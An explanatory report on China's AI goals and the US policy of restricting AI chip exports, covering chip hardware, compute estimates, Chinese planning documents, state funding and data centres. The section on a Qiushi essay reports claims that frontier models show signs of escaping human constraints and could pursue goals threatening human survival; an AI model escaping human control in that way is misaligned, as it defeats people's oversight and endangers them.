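# China's aim to lead in artificial intelligence and the US effort to slow it by denying chips

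## What are AI chips and computing power, and why do they matter for AI?

The United States and China are far ahead of other countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants to lead. In 2017, China's government published a national plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US government has responded mainly by trying to deny China chips. Since October 2022, it has required a licence to send advanced AI chips, or the tools to make them, to Chinese buyers. It reasons that AI depends on these chips, that the United States and its allies control the supply, and that China will progress more slowly without them. People disagree about whether the controls work. Chinese developers keep releasing strong models using fewer and weaker chips, and some critics think the controls have mainly pushed China to build its own chip industry. Supporters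 reply that the shortage is real and will matter more as AI grows.

### What an AI chip does

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training the model on vast amounts of text, images or other data. To produce an answer, a computer multiplies the input by these numbers, adds up the results, and repeats the process for each layer of the model. This takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps.

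An AI chip has thousands of small arithmetic units that multiply and add in parallel, while an ordinary processor works through a few tasks at a time. Nvidia, an American company, designed its graphics processors (GPUs) for video games, but they turned out to suit this parallel arithmetic very well. "Compute" means the computing power available for AI, which engineers measure by how many operations chips can perform per second.

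Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, describes two core parts of an AI chip. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies beside it that holds data and feeds it to the logic. Arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data, so slow memory can limit the performance of a chip with fast logic. Manufacturing equipment limits a single logic die to about 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory.

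A chip's speed also depends on the format of the numbers it processes. According to Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware*, a number with more bits is more precise but takes more storage and compute. Developers have moved to shorter formats over time, and 8 bits is now common.

### Training, experiments and inference

Training builds a model from data. For a language model, the computer predicts the next token (a word or fragment of one), compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error. It repeats this trillions of times. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, takes tens of thousands of chips working together.

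Inference means running the finished model for users, and it has two stages that place different demands on a chip. In "prefill", the chip processes the user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte of data moved. In "decode", it generates the reply one token at a time and repeatedly rereads the model's parameters, so memory bandwidth usually limits the speed. The same chip can be good at one stage and mediocre at the other. Inference has also become part of training, because in reinforcement learning a model generates many attempts at a problem and the developer uses the better ones to adjust it.

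Besides these two uses, experiments take a large share of computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. For OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, final runs came to 9.6% of roughly $5 billion in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, the shares were 22.6% of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million at Z.ai. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the actual computation.

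Serving users is also expensive. OpenAI has around a billion users and split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference that year, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports.

If the final training run uses only a small share of the total compute, a developer with little compute can still complete one good run, but it must run fewer experiments, serve fewer customers, or both. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary that favours the controls, compares compute to factory equipment: a firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many units or try many new designs. On this view, a single impressive Chinese model is weak evidence about the state of Chinese AI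 as a whole.

### Why more compute has tended to give better models

Researchers have found that a language model's prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers increase its parameters and its training data together. Both increases cost compute. A standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations in training, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out the correction. The relationship between compute and error is roughly a power law, so each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying compute again.

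Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, first shipped in 2022, peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a reasonable guess is that it sustains a third of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would finish the training in about three weeks. With chips half as fast, the developer could wait six weeks or use 20,000 of them. Weaker chips therefore make training more expensive but still possible, though the penalty grows with scale. RAND's commentary estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, with higher energy use and more difficulty spreading the work across them.

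Companies have acted as if the trend will continue. The compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations paper in which Chris McGuire argues for keeping the chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's whole computing fleet grew about 17-fold in 2024 and 2025.

Better algorithms substitute for some of this computing power. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware*, a secondary reference site, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the original compute. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and the developer would need about a third of the original compute if the halving time were 14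 months, or less than a twenty-fifth if it were 5.

Algorithmic progress helps a country that is short of chips match what the leaders could do earlier. It helps less with overtaking them, because the leaders can use the same methods on far more hardware and because finding new methods takes experiments. Followers may be able to skip some of those experiments by reading papers, studying rivals' models or training on their outputs. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found that MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits the idea but Z.ai's share does not. They draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

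### Who makes the chips

Chip production starts with design. Nvidia designs chips but owns no factories to make them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's products account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China's leading designer is the telecoms company Huawei, which designs the Ascend line. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists many smaller designers, including Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head and Baidu's Kunlunxin.

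Design is probably the hardware step where China depends least on other countries. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that the BR100, a Chinese chip, was allegedly the fastest on the market when it came out. Software is a bigger obstacle. Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, which has been refined for years. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's site in May 2026 and found that many top developers in both China and the US had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips. Among the notable labs, it could record only Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) using Huawei's Ascend chips.

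A factory, called a foundry, then makes the chips from the design. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the leading chips for Nvidia, Google and Amazon. SMIC, in Shanghai, is China's most advanced foundry. The industry labels each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for denser circuits. TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips on a 3 nm process. SMIC's best process in mass production is in the 7 nm class and fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre. Nvidia last used a 7 nm process for the A100, which it released in 2020.

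Foundries also lose chips to defects, and AI chips are the most likely to be defective because they are so big. In an example from Epoch AI, a process that produces 70% working chips at the size of a phone processor would produce only 12% at 800 square millimetres.

The gap between the foundries comes largely from lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the US government has worked since 2018 to keep them out of China. SMIC instead uses older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can approach the same density by printing a single layer in several passes. This is slower and more expensive, and each extra pass adds another chance of error.

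The last major component is HBM. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. China's CXMT and the smaller XMC are only beginning to produce it in volume. The logic and memory then go into a single package. China is in a better position at this step because its firms have done this kind of assembly for the rest of the world for decades.

Only one company sells EUV machines. Advanced fabrication and HBM are nearly as concentrated, with a handful of suppliers, all in the United States or places friendly to it. Because very little of this supply chain is American alone, a US policy of denying chips depends on the cooperation of one Dutch, one Taiwanese and two Korean companies, as well as Japanese makers of other chipmaking tools.

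### The H100-equivalent

Counting chips is a poor way to measure compute, because one chip can do many times the work of another. Analysts therefore convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database defines the H100-equivalent by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak ÷ H100's peak)

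The H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Huawei has not published an 8-bit figure for the Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, so Epoch AI assumes about twice the 16-bit rating, or 1,500 to 1,600 trillion. The low end of that range is 0.76 of an H100, close to the 0.77 per chip implied by Epoch AI's sales table. The same table lists 215,467 of Nvidia's B300 chips as 544,384 H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 each. One B300 therefore has the computing power of a little over three 910Cs.

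These ratings are theoretical and can overstate or understate a chip's actual performance. McGuire cites tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in which the 910C reached 60% of an H100's performance, well below its rating. Nvidia's H20, a chip it weakened for the Chinese market, rates only about 0.15, yet ChinaTalk argues that it may beat an H100 at inference because its memory is so fast. Software can make a bigger difference than either of these gaps. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia system produced nearly five times as many tokens per second after a change of inference software alone. In the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is still the best common measure available, but it is much better at showing a tenfold difference between two stocks of chips than a 20%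 difference.

### The main actors

China's State Council, the central government's cabinet, issued the 2017 plan. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, steers investment and large infrastructure projects. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and manufacturing, including the chip industry.

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. The White House decides how strict the controls should be and can later change that decision. In December 2025, for example, President Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a chip far stronger than the H20. Congress passes the laws that give BIS its powers and can tighten the controls itself.

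The leading American AI developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax, along with the big internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. Many of these firms do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). MiniMax rents all the compute it uses for research. Developers use rented chips over a network connection, so the chips can be in another country.

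## What have Chinese authorities said they want from AI?

China has set out most of its official aims for AI in three public documents. A 2017 plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In August 2025, the AI Plus programme set targets for spreading AI through the economy, and in March 2026 the 15th Five-Year Plan set national priorities up to 2030. All three combine broad ambitions with a few specific figures. Foreign readers disagree about what kind of leadership the government wants.

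### The 2017 plan

The State Council released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives the whole text in English. DigiChina, a project now based at Stanford University, translates and analyses Chinese technology policy. The State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and wanted China to build a "first-mover advantage". It set out three steps:

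| By | Position China should reach | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the world's advanced countries in overall technology and applications | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

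The plan does not define "core" or "related" industry, so whether China meets the yuan targets depends partly on what officials choose to count. The 2030 goal of being the primary innovation centre is even looser, because there is no test for it and people could judge it by research papers, patents, companies or the quality of models.

The drafters thought China already led in voice and image recognition but lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms and was behind in high-end chips. They wrote this five years before the United States began restricting AI chips, so China's wish to catch up in chips predates the controls.

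Chinese authorities did not foresee how AI would develop. Natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, comes last among the plan's eight key technologies, after virtual reality. The computing section is mostly about supercomputers, and most of the chip research it proposes is on brain-inspired designs. The plan's technical predictions therefore contributed little to China's later success with large language models.

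Much of the text is about domestic problems. The State Council wanted AI to help care for an ageing population, diagnose illness, manage traffic, forecast pollution and assist judges. It also wanted AI for policing and political control, including systems that can "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and help maintain social stability.

National defence appears throughout the plan, and "military-civilian integration" is one of its six main tasks. Universities, companies and military suppliers are to communicate regularly and pass technology in both directions. AI is to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction" (a literal translation of a term for war-gaming). Civilian researchers are to take part in major defence projects, and the civilian and military sides are to share standards and research platforms. The section's length, a single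 paragraph, is weak evidence about its importance, since a government is unlikely to publish the details of its military programmes in a civilian plan.

### What a plan binds anyone to do

A Chinese plan is mainly an instruction from the top of the government to the ministries and local governments below. In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council put a high-level coordinating group in charge and told the Ministry of Science and Technology to set up an office to carry out the work. Ministries had to divide up the tasks, write annual plans and review their progress. The plan contains no budget and no penalty for missing a target. It also gives companies no orders. Under a principle called "market-dominant", they choose their own technical approach while the government offers guidance, funding and favourable rules.

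The plan's four translators published an assessment, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), alongside the text. They found the plan full of vague language and grand ambitions, which they considered typical of such documents, but they disagreed about how much that mattered.

Rogier Creemers contrasted the plan with the American Moon landing, which had one clear objective. The AI plan seemed to him more like a child's list for Santa, with little on how to achieve its goals except by spending money. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to keep rival ministries happy, because the system requires consensus. Even so, he warned against dismissing the plan, since officials put real political influence behind such documents and considerable money follows. He also thought foreigners paid too much attention to the military aims and too little to the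 domestic problems the government was trying to solve.

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw the plan partly as an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to stay relevant as it lost influence. They expected private companies to lead because the companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They wrote that China would probably be among the leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, though perhaps not because of the plan. Elsa Kania took the plan itself more seriously. She saw a detailed research agenda with significant funding, and thought China might overtake the United States.

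Some goals set at lower levels of government are specific enough to test, unlike the aim of being "world-leading". In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a three-year action plan, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). The plan called for Chinese speech recognition to be 96% accurate on average by 2020, and translation between Chinese and English to be over 85% accurate. By the same year, AI chips for data centres were to reach 128 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about an eighth of the H100's peak.

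The 15th Five-Year Plan labels 20 national indicators either "binding" or "anticipatory", according to EUCLERA's English text, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*. Eight are binding, including those for grain and energy production capacity, carbon emissions, forest cover and years of schooling. The government promises to divide up the binding targets and assign them to particular bodies, but for industrial development it promises only to create favourable policies and laws.

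None of the 20 indicators concerns AI. The closest is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030, but that target is anticipatory, not binding. No official is answerable for a shortfall in AI the way one can be for a shortfall in forest cover.

Central government money goes first to the tasks named in the plan, and its major projects get faster approval and priority for land. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on the new plan, Charles Sun of Yale argues that the state influences companies by changing what is profitable, so that they follow national priorities before anyone formally requires it. He says the state does not tell them which models to build or which chips to use.

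### What AI Plus asks people to adopt

The State Council (2025) issued AI Plus as a set of instructions to ministries and provincial governments. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known targets are for adoption to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China is to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

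In the English translation, the percentages, including the 70% target for 2027, are the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents, not the share of companies or of the economy using AI. The devices include internet-connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart-home equipment and wearables. Agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), which the central government republished on its English website, describes the target in the same way. The Chinese original from the State Council (国务院, 2025) is slightly broader because it refers to applications "such as" these devices and agents.

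It is also unclear whether the targets refer to people, households, companies or devices sold. If owning a phone with AI features counts as adoption, China could get much of the way to 90% as people replace their old phones. The target would be far harder to meet if it means companies that rely on agents in their daily work. In either case, the targets measure how widely AI is used, not how good Chinese models are.

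Local governments have nevertheless copied the national targets and sometimes raised them. The south-western municipality of Chongqing issued an action plan in December 2025, 重庆市人民政府办公厅's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). It aims for more than 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national schedule, and more than 80% by 2027. A longer plan from July 2026, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), returns to the national target of 90% by 2030 and adds a local target of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industries of the intelligent economy. The city's targets use nearly the same undefined phrase as the national ones. Local officials evidently take the national target seriously enough to set higher ones, but these targets don't show how much AI anyone is using.

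Ministries have added targets for particular sectors. In a follow-up on manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, they say they want to select 1,000 companies as benchmarks, build a globally leading open-source ecosystem, and have manufacturers make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, according to a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

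AI Plus deals with the supply of AI as well as its use. The State Council promised to support AI chips and the software that runs on them, and to speed up work on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which are very large groups of chips working together. It wanted more efficient ways to train and run models, a natural priority for a country short of chips. It also encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects.

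### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan is the first since the US chip controls began and generative AI became popular. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo, also writing in the DigiChina forum, thinks that AI used to be one priority among many, and that the government is now organising a broad change in industry around it.

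The government promises to "develop high-performance AI chips" and to use "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in integrated circuits and several other technologies. It also wants better advanced manufacturing processes, high-performance processors and high-density memory. The plan gives no target for how many chips to make or how advanced they should be. Triolo takes this as a sign that Beijing has stopped concentrating on catching up in one generation of manufacturing and now also wants to strengthen everything around the chip, including software, data and data centres.

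The Five-Year Plan promises only "feasibility studies" on building large computing clusters, whereas the State Council had asked in AI Plus for faster engineering work on them. The plan's wording is firmer on connecting existing data centres into a national network and sending work to those with spare capacity.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, sees this as a response to the US controls. She argues that more state pressure can do little to speed up chip engineering, but that the state can stop scarce chips from sitting idle in badly planned data centres. She cites figures from a state-backed think tank that put China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28% and the US rate at roughly 60%. She attributes the gap to state companies and agencies running their own scattered systems for years.

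The plan also aims to "strengthen the open-source ecosystem" and help build open-source technology that the whole world can use. Chorzempa points out that this does not stop a developer such as Alibaba from keeping its models closed. The plan's only mention of general AI is the phrase "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", at the end of a sentence that also encourages work on agents, robots and models that handle images and sound.

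Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, thinks the plan has many aspirations but few specifics, much like its predecessors. His example is a promise to open more state research data to companies that doesn't specify who would decide which companies get the data and how much.

### Does "leading" mean building AGI first?

Many Americans see the competition with China as a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks. If AGI is also Beijing's goal, the country that gets there first might gain a lasting advantage, and even a short delay to China's progress could matter a lot. The main alternative view is that Beijing wants to use AI throughout the economy and stop depending on foreign technology, in which case the competition has no end point.

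The official texts offer some support for the AGI reading. In 2017 the State Council wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI, and its research goals included human-machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". The new Five-Year Plan mentions general AI, expresses interest in ultra-large clusters, and calls for seizing the initiative in "fierce international competition". In the plan's list of brain science projects, the government also says it will build "a brain-inspired general intelligence system".

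Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks the phrase about pathways is as close as the plan comes to mentioning AGI. The brain-science line suggests she slightly understates the case, but a line in a list of neuroscience projects does not amount to a national race. The competitive language is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in the Five-Year Plan it refers to China's development as a whole.

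Translation adds to the uncertainty. Costigan argues that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, means "general-purpose" AI, which emphasises how many uses a system has. American definitions usually emphasise how closely a system resembles human intelligence. Triolo, writing in the same forum, translates the same passage as a call to explore artificial general intelligence (AGI). Chinese researchers also use the term for AGI, so we cannot tell from the wording alone which meaning the drafters intended.

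There is much more evidence for the other reading. The headline targets of AI Plus are about using AI, and its section on improving models does not mention general AI. The Five-Year Plan describes applications of AI in factories, farms, hospitals, schools and government offices, and devotes a whole part to self-reliance in science and technology. The government's annual work report for 2026 did not mention AGI, according to Costigan. She concludes that officials consider AGI worth researching but do not want to stake the country's future on it.

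Chorzempa warns against overstating the contrast with the United States. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also promotes the spread of AI and supports open models, and it states its aim as "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Chinese planners also use military metaphors. He thinks the two countries differ most over the role of the state, since Washington mainly wants to remove obstacles for companies while Beijing wants to help supply them with chips, data and computing power.

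Some Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has publicly said he wants to create it. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. China's companies could therefore draw it into a race to AGI without the government deciding to start one.

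The published documents fit a goal of self-reliance and widespread use better than a state-led race to AGI. But they reveal nothing about secret programmes, and the government could change its mind quickly. A decision to build an ultra-large cluster and reserve it for one or two leading developers would be a strong sign of such a change. The dispute over China's goals has only a limited bearing on the US chip controls, because running AI in every factory and government office would also take a great many chips.

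Both readings also leave unclear what it would mean for a country to lead. Triolo and Webster pointed out in 2017 that many uses of AI depend on local languages, maps and data. A company could offer Chinese users the best language technology in the world and still have nothing comparable to sell abroad.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), published an unusually strong warning about advanced AI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on global AI governance, Qing Yuan (青原) (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with what people expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

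The phrase "intelligence explosion" usually refers to AI improving itself faster and faster. The Chinese term, 智能爆发, is less definite, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as a looser "burst" of intelligence. Even on that reading, the author was clearly writing about people losing control of AI. That goes well beyond the State Council's worries in 2017, when it named jobs as the near-term concern and social ethics as the long-term one, and mentioned "robot alienation" only in passing.

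The warning is one sentence in a long essay, after passages on faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan called for more international cooperation, with a central role for the United Nations, but did not propose slowing AI down. Qing Yuan also complained that "certain countries" keep imposing export controls and breaking up the global AI supply chain. The warning about losing control thus also serves as an argument against American policy, though that does not make the concern insincere.

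The essay's weight is a matter of judgement, but *Qiushi*'s editors would be unlikely to print such a claim if the leadership considered it unacceptable. *Qiushi* is the Party's main journal for explaining its doctrine and regularly publishes Xi Jinping's speeches. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called the essay's language the strongest on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, as jacquesthibs reports. The journal's website then repeated the warning word for word in a shorter article on 27 November, 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so an editorial oversight is very unlikely.

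But the *Qiushi* essay is not a government order, so it gives ministries no tasks and sets no rules for companies. Some readers take it as the journal's own view and see no change of policy. Qing Yuan drew heavily on a speech Xi gave at the World AI Conference in July 2026. The essay quotes four points from the speech, including greater awareness of risk and keeping AI "safe and controllable", but the sentence about human survival is Qing Yuan's own.

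Two months earlier, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks that researchers at Anthropic were warning about. The Five-Year Plan also includes safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Four days after the essay appeared, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI at their meeting in Shenzhen. According to jacquesthibs, China's official record of that meeting is short and adds little detail.

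## How does the Chinese state turn its goals into money, power and data centres?

The 2017 plan has no budget, so money for AI comes mainly from state investment funds, cheap bank loans and local subsidies for computing time. The government also steers data centres towards regions with spare electricity and tells some buyers to choose Chinese chips over Nvidia's. Officials developed most of these tools for industry in general, and the tools suit factories and power stations better than research on AI models.

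### The national chip fund

In 2014 the central government created the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to buy shares in Chinese chip companies. The companies do not have to repay the money, and the fund can later sell its shares and invest elsewhere. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) reports that the fund raised 139 billion yuan in its first round, 200 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The third round is for chip design and chipmaking equipment. Equipment is an obvious priority because Chinese foundries cannot buy the best foreign machines.

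The fund has become one of the industry's main owners. In June 2026 it became the third-largest shareholder in SMIC through a record buyout on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology companies (Cao, 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*).

The fund's record is mixed. It reported a 125% return on its first-round investments in listed companies between 2014 and 2019, unusually good for a Chinese state fund. But a rising share price doesn't mean a company has caught up technically. In 2022, investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

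The government now wants other state investors to supply "patient" capital, which can wait many years for a return. In July 2026, the state-owned insurer China Life was preparing a chip fund of about $737 million (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

### Guidance funds

The Big Fund is the most famous of China's government guidance funds, whose number grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 by 2024. A ministry, province or city puts in the first money, chooses the industries and usually hires professional managers. State companies, state banks and some private investors add more. By 2025 these backers had promised over 13 trillion yuan (about $1.8 trillion), but the funds had invested only about half of it.

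*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces 1,863 of these funds, which had total capital of $912 billion by mid-2023. Nearly three-quarters of the money went into other funds before it reached a company, so the paper follows it through four layers of ownership. AI companies received 23% of the total, or roughly $210 billion. This probably overstates support for AI, because the paper's list of 1.4 million "AI firms" comes from business registration records, and many of them may have little to do with developing the technology.

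Local funds have often been poor at backing risky technology. According to DiPippo and colleagues, more than half used contracts that made a start-up buy back its shares if it missed a target for revenue or a stock market listing. This made the investment much like a loan. The funds typically lasted six or seven years, while many hardware companies need 12 to 15 years to develop their products.

Many funds must also invest within their own city or province, even when the best companies are elsewhere. Cities have therefore competed to finance the same kinds of chip factories and electric car projects. One of the worst failures was Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, an unqualified company that collapsed after receiving large state investments.

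Much of the promised money never arrived. Governments had relied heavily on land sales to pay for the funds, and land revenue fell sharply after 2020 as the property market slumped. In a 2023 study cited by DiPippo and colleagues, Wei, Ang and Jia found that only 26% of 1,849 guidance funds had reached their target size by 2021. Only about a third had made any investment. Headline totals for Chinese state funds can therefore greatly overstate the money actually raised.

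The central government has tried to fix these problems. In January 2025 the State Council told provinces to merge funds and avoid duplicate projects, and said managers who had done proper checks could be excused for ordinary losses. Rules issued in January 2026 added lists of approved and forbidden investments, and yearly reviews. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the money is being better spent. They note that earlier reforms were also ambitious and that local governments carried them out unevenly.

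Bank loans are another large source of support, though a less visible one. In 2024 the central bank set up a 500 billion yuan programme of cheap funding for banks that lend for innovation and new equipment. The OECD estimates that below-market interest rates saved the Chinese companies in its database more than 2% of their revenue in 2023, a higher share than in any other region it studied. Such loans are much more useful to a manufacturer expanding a factory than to an AI start-up with few assets and uncertain income.

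### State money beside private money

State investors have become common in Chinese technology finance. About one in three start-ups took money directly from a state institution between 2019 and 2023, according to investment bank data in KrASIA's *Beneath the bureaucracy*. Cheng, Xu and Yang (2026) found in *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* that government venture capital has gradually come to grow faster than private venture capital since 2014. Both go into similar industries, but government money leans more towards manufacturing.

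Even so, state funds are small compared with what the largest American companies spend. Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese industrial policy, compared the two countries in his testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026). The table shows his figures alongside the latest round of the chip fund.

| Investor | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, third round | about $48 billion | raised in 2024, invested over several years |
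| China's national venture capital guidance fund | $138 billion | announced in 2025, for several technologies |
| Alibaba | over $53 billion | three years |
| Microsoft | about $80 billion | 2025 |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $650 billion | 2026 |

The four American companies plan to spend about as much each month as Alibaba plans to spend in three years. On average, each is spending roughly nine times as much a year as Alibaba.

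These amounts aren't perfectly comparable. Alibaba is only one of several big Chinese buyers, and the American companies are also building for customers around the world. The Big Fund buys stakes in chip companies, while the cloud companies buy finished chips and buildings. But the gap is too large for these differences to explain. Chan attributes Chinese developers' shortage of compute to a lack of capital as well as to US chip controls, which suggests that many of them would still have far less compute than their American rivals if the controls disappeared.

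### Computing vouchers and data centres in the west

Local governments also subsidise computing time through "compute vouchers", which American Affairs, a US policy journal, lists among the Chinese state's main tools, along with data centres, industry funds and requirements to buy certain products. A city gives a start-up a voucher that covers part of the bill for renting chips in a data centre. This helps young companies that cannot afford their own hardware, but it adds no chips to the national supply, so if chips are scarce, vouchers mainly change who gets to use them.

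The central government's main programme for siting data centres is "East Data, West Computing". In February 2022 the NDRC and other agencies approved eight computing hubs, four of them in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. These four areas have cheap land and plenty of wind, solar or hydroelectric power, but most customers are in the crowded east. Sending data is easier than sending electricity. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through optical fibre, so distance hardly matters for training a model or for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer. It matters more for services that need an instant response, such as controlling factory machinery.

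The programme has become part of the planned national network for sharing spare computing capacity. Chan (2025) writes in *China's AI industrial policy* that poorly built data centres have been a problem for the network and that China's total capacity remains far behind America's. A local government can put up a building and fill it with chips fairly quickly, but it is harder to connect thousands of chips well enough to train a large model and to find customers for them.

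Idle capacity is a problem for a country that cannot buy all the chips it wants. China's existing equipment could do more than twice as much work if it matched the American utilisation rate, going by the figures Schaefer cites. But those figures cover cloud computing in general, and many underused machines may be unsuitable for AI.

### Electricity

China has a much clearer advantage in electricity. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, about 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026). It also added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity that year, about 80% of it solar and wind, according to Chan's testimony. The government plans to add another 1,500 gigawatts between 2026 and 2030, which is more than the European Union's total installed capacity. That would average 300 gigawatts a year, well below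 the pace of 2025.

Capacity figures somewhat overstate how much electricity solar and wind supply, because solar panels produce nothing at night and turbines stop when the air is still. Even so, data centres are a small load for a grid as large as China's. The International Energy Agency expects all US data centres to use 426 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, which is 4% of what China generated in 2025.

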